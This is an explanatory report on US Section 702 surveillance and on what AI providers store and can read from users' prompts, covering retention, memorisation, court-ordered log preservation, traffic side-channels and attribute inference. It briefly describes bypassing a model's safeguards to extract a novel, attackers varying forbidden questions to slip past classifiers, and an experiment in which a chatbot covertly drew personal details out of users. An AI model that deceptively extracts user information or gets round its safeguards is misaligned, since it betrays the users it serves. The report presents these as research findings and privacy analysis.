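The best public figure for the volume of communications comes from an October 2011 opinion by Judge John Bates of the surveillance court, which the government declassified in 2013. Bates wrote that the NSA acquired more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91 percent from internet companies and 9 percent from upstream collection. Upstream collection, though smaller, caused most of the legal trouble. It swept in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and Bates ruled that the NSA's handling of some of this material violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The NSA tightened its rules, and in 2017 it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a selector.

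ODNI now publishes the number of targets each year but not the number of communications.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets under Section 702 | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Targets under FISA's individual court orders | 759 | 602 | 606 |
| Search terms for Americans (NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center) | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Search terms for Americans (FBI, December to November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

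The number of foreign targets rose 20 percent in 2025. It has risen every year except 2020 since ODNI began publishing it, and it is almost four times the 2013 figure of 89,138.

Under ODNI's definition, a target can be a person, a group, an organisation or a foreign power, so one target may represent many people. But ODNI counts one person with three accounts as three targets if the agencies have not yet connected the accounts. ODNI reports a single total for PRISM and upstream collection and does not divide it by country or subject.

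The biggest omission is everyone who writes to a target. In July 2014 the *Post* examined about 160,000 email and instant-message conversations that Snowden had supplied from Section 702 collection. Nearly nine in ten account holders in them were not the intended targets. The sample may not have been typical, but most people write to many others, so correspondents probably far outnumber targets.

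Dividing the 250 million communications from 2011 by the 89,138 targets in 2013, the earliest year with a count, gives about 2,800 per target. At that rate, the targets of 2025 would have produced nearly a billion communications. This is a rough estimate, and the true number could be very different, because people have changed how they communicate and the agencies may now choose different kinds of targets.

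### What counts as foreign intelligence

The TFTP agreement confines searches to terrorism, but Section 702 has no such limit. FISA's definition of foreign intelligence information covers attacks, sabotage, weapons of mass destruction and foreign spying. It also covers information about a foreign power or territory that relates to the national defence, security or foreign affairs of the United States. This last category is wide enough to include a friendly government's private views on a trade negotiation or a ministry's plans for buying aircraft.

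One of the court's standing certifications concerns foreign governments and related entities. The 2010 version, which the *Post* published in June 2014, listed 193 countries, leaving out only Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and also named bodies such as the World Bank and the European Union. Analysts could choose targets to learn about any listed government, but a listing did not mean that the NSA was watching that government. Another Snowden document, an NSA summary of a week of PRISM reporting from February 2013, covered topics including trade in Japan, energy and political affairs in Mexico, and oil in Venezuela.

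In April 2024, Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that cause overdose deaths. The government applied for a certification to collect this information. The surveillance court refused it on 20 February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. The agencies changed the rules, and the court approved the certification on 9 April. Only the CIA and the NSA may acquire data under it for their own use.

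The United States also spied on allies by means other than PRISM, though PRISM often gets the blame. In the best-known case, *Der Spiegel* reported in October 2013 that the NSA had targeted the mobile phone of Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor. The reports suggested that the NSA used listening equipment at the American embassy in Berlin. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had also spied on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway through a Danish partnership that gave it access to cables. These cases are evidence of what Washington wanted to know about its allies, but they don't show what it collected from internet companies.

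The NSA used PRISM to monitor Tony Fullman, a New Zealander who campaigned for democracy in Fiji. *The Intercept* reported in 2016 that the agency had collected his emails and Facebook messages in 2012, while New Zealand's authorities suspected a plot to kill Fiji's military ruler. The logs ran to more than 190 pages. Nobody ever charged Fullman. The NSA gained access to years of his private correspondence because of an ally's mistaken suspicion, and he would not have known without the leak.

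Foreign firms have one explicit protection, in Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022. The order forbids agencies to collect foreign trade secrets in order to give American companies a competitive advantage. Agencies may still collect trade secrets to protect national security, which could justify a lot of collection in industries such as semiconductors and energy. Outsiders cannot check why an agency wanted a particular document.

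### Value and compliance

In 2023 the Oversight Board concluded that Section 702 made the United States safer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Report on Section 702*. On 2 April 2026 the board's staff reported that 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained information obtained under Section 702, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). They also credited the programme with helping American diplomats negotiate the release of hostages.

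The 63 percent figure is good evidence that analysts rely on the material, but weaker evidence of how much they would lose without it, because an article counts even if it only uses an intercepted email to confirm what a human source had already reported. The figure is also consistent with the broad legal definition, since the daily brief covers much more than terrorism.

The compliance record is mixed, and most of the known failures involve searches for Americans, whose messages enter the collection when they write to a foreign target. In 2023, the board identified these searches as a leading privacy risk, according to Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023). It also identified batch searches, which run many terms under a single justification. The FBI has admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and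 for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits, quotes the board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021. The board also found that the FBI struggled to give examples of the unique value of searches for Americans in criminal investigations.

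In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to justify each such search in writing and get approval first. The number of search terms had fallen by about 90 percent by the following November. The 2026 staff report put compliance with the targeting rules above 99.8 percent, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). An error rate of 0.2 percent among 349,823 targets would still mean about 700 mistakes. An analyst can also follow the procedure and still choose a target who was not worth watching.

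In 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes civil liberties groups that dismissed the staff report for this reason. The staff had access to classified material, so their figures deserve attention, but a board whose members could disagree with one another no longer backs those figures. The staff even suggested that the FBI's reluctance to search the collected data for Americans might cause it to miss threats.

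The surveillance court has raised doubts about the low search counts. When it renewed the programme on 17 March 2026, it expressed concern about tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use to filter the raw data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center, relying on press reports of the secret opinion, argues that agents used such filters to look for Americans' messages without following the 2024 rules. If so, the published totals omit some searches. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), who has read the opinion, told colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses". The administration did not release the opinion by the date the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had requested.

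Much less is public about mistakes that affect foreigners. The agencies must report improper targeting of foreigners to the court, but Congress and the press mainly ask about Americans, who have constitutional rights at stake and can vote.

### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 by two years, to 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal President Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the law for ten days, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 30 April, Congress passed a second short extension, into June. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some House Republicans were frustrated because the Senate would not take up a three-year bill the House had passed the day before.

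The main dispute was over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans. In early June a three-year compromise without a warrant requirement seemed possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was in line to oversee it. The House voted down a last extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired the next day, for the first time since 2008, as the privacy group EPIC (2026) had predicted.

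Collection continued anyway, because the law's transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The court's March 2026 approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Until then, internet companies must still hand over data and are still protected from liability.

If Congress passes nothing by that date, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target whose communications they want to collect in the United States, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A foreign ministry would qualify, because FISA counts a government and its parts as a foreign power, but an engineer at a private foreign company usually would not. Only 606 people and organisations were under such orders in 2025, so the agencies could hardly move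 all their present targets to this system. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and supporters of the programme want to renew it before that Congress convenes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act early and expects a law passed in 2027 to be "a very different 702". *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that Wyden and other critics oppose a renewal without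 major reforms. Congress had still not renewed the law by that date.

The courts may be the first to settle whether the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for a U.S. person. In February 2025 a federal district court in New York ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that it generally does. No court had ruled this way before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), and the decision contradicted a 2024 ruling of the surveillance court. The judge still let prosecutors keep their evidence because the agents had followed the approved rules in good faith. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

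A warrant requirement would do little to protect foreigners. An agency could still collect a foreign ministry's email and search it for the names of foreign officials. The expiry of the court's approval would affect foreigners far more.

### The European court cases

Europeans could not vote for members of Congress, but they could invoke EU data protection law, which limits the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker safeguards. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where the NSA could collect it through PRISM. Facebook relied on Safe Harbour, an arrangement from 2000 under which American companies promised to follow European privacy principles.

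On 6 October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the decision behind Safe Harbour. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life. It also objected that Europeans had no legal remedy. The companies' promises could not solve either problem, because American law required them to comply with the government's demands.

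A replacement, Privacy Shield, followed in 2016, and the court struck that down too, on 16 July 2020. This time it examined Section 702 directly and found that the law did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary. It also found that the American official assigned to hear Europeans' complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts, but only if they ensured adequate protection in practice. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers under such contracts.

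The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 10 July 2023 and relies on Executive Order 14086. The order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality. It also lets people in qualifying countries complain to an official at ODNI and then to a new Data Protection Review Court inside the executive branch. Complainants are not told whether they were watched. They are told only that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

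Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, holding that the new review court was independent enough and that its checks after collection were sufficient. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court judged the framework by the facts of 2023, before the Oversight Board, which the European Commission had cited as one of the safeguards, lost its quorum. In September 2025 what remained of the board reported that the agencies had updated their policies to comply with the executive order. But a president can revoke it without Congress, and Section 702 itself still has no proportionality rule for foreigners.

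All these cases concern personal data, so they offer little help to a company worried about its designs or a ministry worried about its negotiating position, unless the documents also contain information about identifiable people.

### What the disclosures cost American companies

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, predicted that American cloud companies would lose between $22 billion and $35 billion in sales over three years. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion. Both forecasts depended on assumptions about how many foreign customers would leave.

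Some customers did leave. In June 2014, the German government announced that it would end a contract with Verizon, an American telecommunications company, citing the surveillance revelations. In December 2013, Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a $4.5 billion deal. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances, though Brazil's government also cited price and access to technology.

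The wider exodus of customers did not happen. Amazon's cloud sales rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015. Sales might have risen faster without Snowden's disclosures, though this is impossible to measure. Most customers evidently found the services too useful, or the alternatives too poor, to leave over surveillance they could not see.

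## What an AI provider receives, keeps and can read

Governments now send AI companies some of the same kinds of documents they keep in their email. For example, British civil servants sort replies to public consultations with Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. Those replies are hardly secret, but a question about a secret document would reach the provider in much the same way, and the provider's computers would normally need the document in readable form to answer it.

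### One request, from laptop to model and back

Suppose an official in a fisheries ministry is preparing for a negotiation over fishing quotas and asks a model that OpenAI runs to find the weak points in a 40-page draft of the country's position. Software first assembles a prompt from the question, the draft, standing instructions and the earlier parts of the conversation. It includes the instructions and earlier conversation each time because the model itself retains nothing between requests.

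The laptop encrypts the prompt with TLS, the protocol that also protects online banking. The ministry's internet company can see when the laptop exchanges data with OpenAI and how much, but cannot read the draft. The prompt is decrypted when it arrives. According to OpenAI's developer guide, Cloudflare, a contractor that routes internet traffic, decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's American and European regional addresses. Cloudflare may therefore handle the readable draft before OpenAI does.

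The provider's computers then split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, convert them to numbers and run the numbers through the model. An ordinary model could not make use of encrypted text, because it looks random. Special hardware and cryptography can shield a prompt even at this stage, but most services do not use them. Programs called classifiers also check prompts and answers for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to make a weapon. The answer travels back a few tokens at a time over the same encrypted connection.

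Several copies of the exchange may remain. OpenAI can keep the prompt, the answer and the classifiers' results in its abuse monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days. If the ministry's software uses features that save files or conversations, OpenAI stores those separately, sometimes until the customer deletes them. The machine that ran the model may hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours, so that a second question about the same draft takes less computing. OpenAI also collects metadata about the account and its use.

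OpenAI encrypts the data it stores for business customers. This protects the draft from someone who steals a disk, but not from OpenAI unless the ministry alone holds the key.

Company rules determine whether a person may read stored conversations. For business conversations with its most capable models, Anthropic promises in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that no employee can read stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after a classifier flags it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. These measures should stop a curious employee, but they offer less protection against the company's management or a government that can give the company orders, because whoever controls the system can change who has access.

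### What arrives besides typed questions

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* listed what people entrust to the company, including conversations, files, credentials, memories, searches, payment information and agents that act for the user. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* adds images, audio, video, and the user's network address, device details and rough location. Users can also choose to share their exact location or their address book, which gives OpenAI the contact details of people who may never have used its products.

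A user can connect a mailbox or an online drive to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, so that it can look things up there. ChatGPT stores the material it uses with the conversation. According to OpenAI's help pages, disconnecting the mailbox stops future access but does not remove that material. Files can outlast the conversation because ChatGPT may save them in a separate library. ChatGPT also keeps notes about a user, called memories, and carries them into later conversations, so they may summarise months of someone's work.

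Agents send the provider far more text than the user types. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with the help of other software. The model runs on the provider's machines, so it cannot open a file on the user's computer directly. It requests the file from a program on that computer, which sends the contents back in the next prompt. Search results, web pages and error messages reach the provider in the same way. If a programmer types 20 words asking an agent to repair a fault, and the agent opens 60 files of 1,000 words each, the provider receives 60,020 words, including the contents of files the programmer may not have looked at for years.

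A person who attaches a contract has decided to share it, but an agent picks files as it works, and few users will check every choice. If the agent can search a whole code repository, which holds a program's files and usually their past versions, it may also send the provider a password that somebody left in a settings file. The order of the agent's steps shows what a firm tried, which attempts failed and what it did next. A mailbox contains little of this, because people seldom email each other their abandoned attempts.

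When a user connects another company's service to an AI provider, that company also receives data. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that since July 2026 the policy has described what these companies receive and what Anthropic receives in return. The companies apply their own storage rules, so deleting a conversation at the AI provider may leave copies elsewhere.

### How long the material stays

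Retention depends more on the type of account than on the company. OpenAI's rules for chats are in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's rules for Claude, its family of models, are in *How long do you store my data?* for individuals and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. The table gives the standard terms as of November 2026, except where a row has another date.

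| Service | Ordinary storage | Longer storage | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | For security or legal reasons | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As the customer's administrators decide | If the law requires it | Only if the customer agrees |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Logs up to 30 days; some saved material until deletion | For safety or legal reasons | Only if the customer agrees |
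| Claude, individual accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years de-identified if the user allows training | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their classifier scores up to 7 | If the user allows it |
| Claude's programming interface | Up to 30 days for most models | Flagged content up to 2 years, its classifier scores up to 7 | Only if the customer agrees |
| Google's Gemini, individual accounts (2025) | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years | Yes, unless the user turns off saving |
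| DeepSeek, individual accounts (February 2025) | No fixed limit, on servers in China | For legal reasons | Yes |

The last row applies only to the service the Chinese company DeepSeek runs itself. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. A ministry that uses one through a European hosting company sends its prompts to that company and nothing to DeepSeek.

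A 30-day limit on keeping logs offers less protection than it seems to. If a ministry's 500 officials each send ten requests a day, 22 days a month, the logs will hold about 110,000 requests at any time. An intruder who copied them once would get a month of the ministry's work. Someone with permanent access could copy every request as it arrived, however soon the provider deleted it. Outsiders have found such logs before. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz discovered a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats in plain text.

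An official who pastes a document into a personal account puts it under the consumer terms, whatever contract the ministry has signed. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that the employer may not control the settings or even know what the official has submitted. In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version built for US government agencies, which can run it in their own Microsoft cloud. Ministries in other countries will therefore usually be on the same terms as a business customer such as a bank.

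### Zero data retention and its limits

Large customers can ask for zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and answers once it has served the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff cannot review content covered by the term. OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse, because American law requires it to report them, and features that save files or conversations still store them. OpenAI can also withdraw the term for particular models and customers, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

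Anthropic ended the option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026 and required customers to accept at least 30 days' storage, even if they bought the models through another company. Anthropic argued that some misuse shows up only when software compares many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each looks like a single failed attempt. A spying campaign may likewise consist of small tasks that each look harmless.

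This is a good reason to keep data, but it creates a conflict for any user with secrets, because software that connects a hacker's requests across several weeks could also connect a ministry's. Many banks and other regulated firms objected to the storage. OpenAI saw an opportunity, and in August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it expected to make such storage unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a plan similar to OpenAI's in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can again have zero data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and its two predecessors, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though Anthropic may withdraw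 this option.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems can both keep the stored text on computers that the customer controls, where automated checks examine related requests for signs of misuse. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer. An intruder or a court would therefore find much less at the provider. But each new prompt reaches the provider's machines in readable form, and the customer has to trust that the checking software reports only what the provider says it does.

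### Cloud companies and the location of data

Many organisations buy AI models from the cloud company that already hosts their other software. If they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, the stored prompts stay in Amazon's cloud, and Google's equivalent product keeps them in Google's cloud. Amazon also sells Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic handles the data stored under that product. A ministry could easily confuse the two Amazon products and be wrong about which company holds its drafts.

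Buying through a cloud company can therefore reduce what the AI developer keeps, but the cloud company then holds the data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American, so a foreign ministry that buys through one of them is still entrusting its data to an American company.

Customers can also pay to keep data in a particular region. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but guarantees local inference only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Japanese customer's stored files can stay in Japan while the model that processes them runs elsewhere. Account details, billing records and usage statistics may leave the region in any case. Locally stored files are still within reach of American law if an American company holds them.

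### What training can carry into a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token in its training text. If a passage appears often enough, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word. The model could therefore, in principle, reproduce a conversation used for training when a stranger asks the right question.

In 2025, Anthropic began asking individual users whether it could train on their new chats and coding sessions. A user who agrees makes the whole conversation available for training, according to an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's help page. Raw content from a connected drive is excluded unless someone copies it into the chat. A user who later opts out excludes future chats, but Anthropic cannot remove old ones from a model it has already trained.

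Companies try to remove identifying details from data before training models on it. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released publicly in April 2026, redacts details such as names and bank account numbers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). OpenAI (2025) had earlier said the filter could distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. This kind of filter protects personal information but does not remove other secrets. For example, the fisheries ministry's draft might contain the sentence "We will accept a 12 percent cut if Norway drops its claim to the northern grounds." That sentence reveals the ministry's position but contains no personal details to redact.

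Language models can memorise text from their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that they suspected were memorised, and found that 604 contained text copied from its training data. They later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated often in the training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to output training text instead, and they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

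More recent models still memorise long texts. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. They got 95.8 percent of it, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent without a bypass, and GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent before refusing to continue.

A popular novel is close to the worst case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. A firm's contract would probably appear in the training data only once, and a rival would need to guess how it begins. A given private document is therefore unlikely to resurface word for word, though Carlini and colleagues recovered some passages that appeared in only one document. Outsiders can't measure the risk for conversations, because they don't know which conversations a company trained on.

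These experiments also count copied words, so they would miss a borrowed idea. In September 2026, OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). Memorisation mainly matters to users who worry about their competitors, because the provider itself can read what a customer wrote in its logs for as long as it keeps them.

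### When a court stops deletion

The providers' deletion periods all have an exception for legal obligations. That exception came to cover much of ChatGPT's traffic on 13 May 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles.

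OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explained that the order applied to ChatGPT's free and individual paid accounts, its Team plan for small businesses and most use of the programming interface. The order covered chats that users had deleted. It did not affect the Enterprise and education plans or customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company still held some data from April to September, though it no longer had to keep conversations from most of Europe.

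The plaintiffs then asked OpenAI to hand over 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million, out of the tens of billions it stores. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million itself and supply only the relevant ones. Wang ordered it to produce them all, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. In his view, the smaller sample, the removal of identities and the restrictions on the lawyers' use of the data protected privacy well enough. The users had no part in the case, and most presumably didn't know about it.

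OpenAI first removed identities with software that made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 950 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". In January, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. If making a conversation safe requires as many redactions as the first version made, little of interest remains, and a lighter filter leaves more for a reader to recognise. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

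OpenAI and the publishers suing it disagree about whether the company can search its users' conversations. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer told the court that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court this July to punish OpenAI for this and other statements. They allege that it kept recent chats in searchable "30-day tables" and had already assembled a separate set of 78 million de-identified conversations. They also allege that it kept deleting logs after the preservation order, including over a million that belonged in the sample of 20 million.

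An OpenAI spokesman called the accusations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). If the publishers are right about the searching, OpenAI could search recent conversations for a company's name as easily as for a newspaper article. Even if they are wrong, OpenAI could build such a tool, since the engineer's objections were about time and cost.

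*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment in early November 2026. At least one other company has faced such requests. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* complains that the judge and the *Times* both cited Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit.

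### What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

An outsider can learn something about a conversation without the provider's help. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not their length. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet company or an intelligence agency with access to a cable, can record the size and timing of the pieces. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used the sizes alone to deduce the topic of 55 percent of the answers they intercepted and to reconstruct 29 percent of them fairly accurately.

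In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) extended the method to 28 models from major providers. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They sent the questions to each model, recorded the encrypted answers and trained software to pick out the answers about money laundering by the size and timing of their packets. The software often scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations it finds with how often its alarms are correct.

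A real observer would face a harder task because very few people ask about the chosen topic. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering, software that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others will raise about ten false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that at this ratio, for many models, an observer could set the software to find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

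That estimate goes somewhat beyond what the data can establish. Even if the software had made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could be as high as one in 3,900 (at 95 percent confidence, 3 / 11,716). At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, while the software would usually miss the one real case. An observer would also have to choose the topic in advance and train the software on the right model. The method is therefore better for listing people to investigate further than for proving what any of them asked.

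McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy packets as defences. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. Padding does not hide the time of a session or the provider's address, so an observer could still notice a foreign ministry using AI late into the night before a summit.

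## How prompts can be turned into intelligence

Stored prompts become intelligence when someone extracts a fact they wanted and did not have, such as the lowest offer a ministry would accept. Spy agencies do not publish how they would do this, so the public evidence comes from academic experiments on people's public writing, AI companies' analyses of their own users' conversations, and the comparable records that search engines have kept since the 1990s.

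### Reading one account over time

In August 2006 AOL, then a large American internet company, published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 customers had made over three months. AOL meant the file for academics and had replaced each name with a number. But each customer kept the same number throughout, so anybody could read one person's searches in order. Within days the *New York Times* had traced No. 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Arnold had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, for several people surnamed Arnold and for houses sold in a nearby development. Very few people would have made all of these searches, even though thousands could have made any one of them.

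An analyst with access to a provider's records could read an AI account in the same way. The analyst, or a model, would sort everything the account sent by the time of each request, note the names, places, sums and tasks in each conversation, and add them to a chronological profile, correcting earlier entries where necessary. Suppose a company's lawyer asks about Brazil's merger rules in January, has a letter to a Brazilian firm's shareholders translated in March, and polishes an announcement to staff in May. Each task could be routine, but the sequence suggests a takeover and roughly when it will become public.

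*ProfiLLM* (2025) describes an automated system that estimates how much a chatbot's user knows about computer security and updates the estimate as the conversation goes on. Its developers tested it on 1,760 conversations with 263 simulated users, so the results are weak evidence of how well such a profile would fit real people. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how users react to facts deduced from their own chat histories, notes that separate disclosures can together reveal something the user did not expect to disclose.

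OpenAI already profiles accounts to find users under 18. Its system considers the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and how use changes over time, OpenAI announced in January 2026. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. The system can override the date of birth the user gave, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Before the launch of a planned "adult mode", it mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with the restrictions for teenagers. OpenAI can measure and correct these errors by checking ages against identity documents, but an analyst trying to deduce a secret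 plan would seldom get such feedback.

The method also assumes that one account means one person. A department that shares a login will look like a single official with improbably wide duties, and an official who divides work between two providers will leave gaps in both records.

### Deducing what nobody wrote

A language model can infer useful facts that a text never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, deduced that the commuter lived in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

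Staab and colleagues tested this ability on 5,814 comments by 520 randomly chosen Reddit users, taken from forums likely to contain personal details. They first spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They kept the 1,066 answers they were at least fairly certain of. Then they gave the comments to nine models and asked for three guesses at each attribute, with the best first. Unlike the researchers, the models could not see the forums' names or look things up online.

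GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its three guesses did 95.2 percent of the time. It was most accurate when guessing sex (97.8 percent) and least accurate when guessing income (62.5 percent). The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time, which would cut 112 hours of work to 28 minutes.

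These scores measure agreement with the researchers, who could not check their own answers with the Reddit users. They also cover only facts that a careful reader could find, so a model that guesses an income without evidence loses no marks if the researchers left that person's income blank. An analyst would meet many such guesses and would have to judge them by the reasons the model gives.

Deleting the obvious clues gives only partial protection. After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a Microsoft tool that removes places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent. Accuracy across the attributes fell by 41 percentage points for the answers that the researchers had found easiest, but by only 8 for the hardest, because those depended on slang and context that the tool did not flag as personal.

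A provider could also have its chatbot draw personal information out of users. In another experiment, Staab and colleagues told a GPT-4 chatbot to chat pleasantly while secretly working out the user's location, age and sex. The simulated users were told not to reveal these facts, but the chatbot still got 59.2 percent of them right over 224 conversations. A suspicious user might notice such leading questions, but would not see the provider reading stored prompts.

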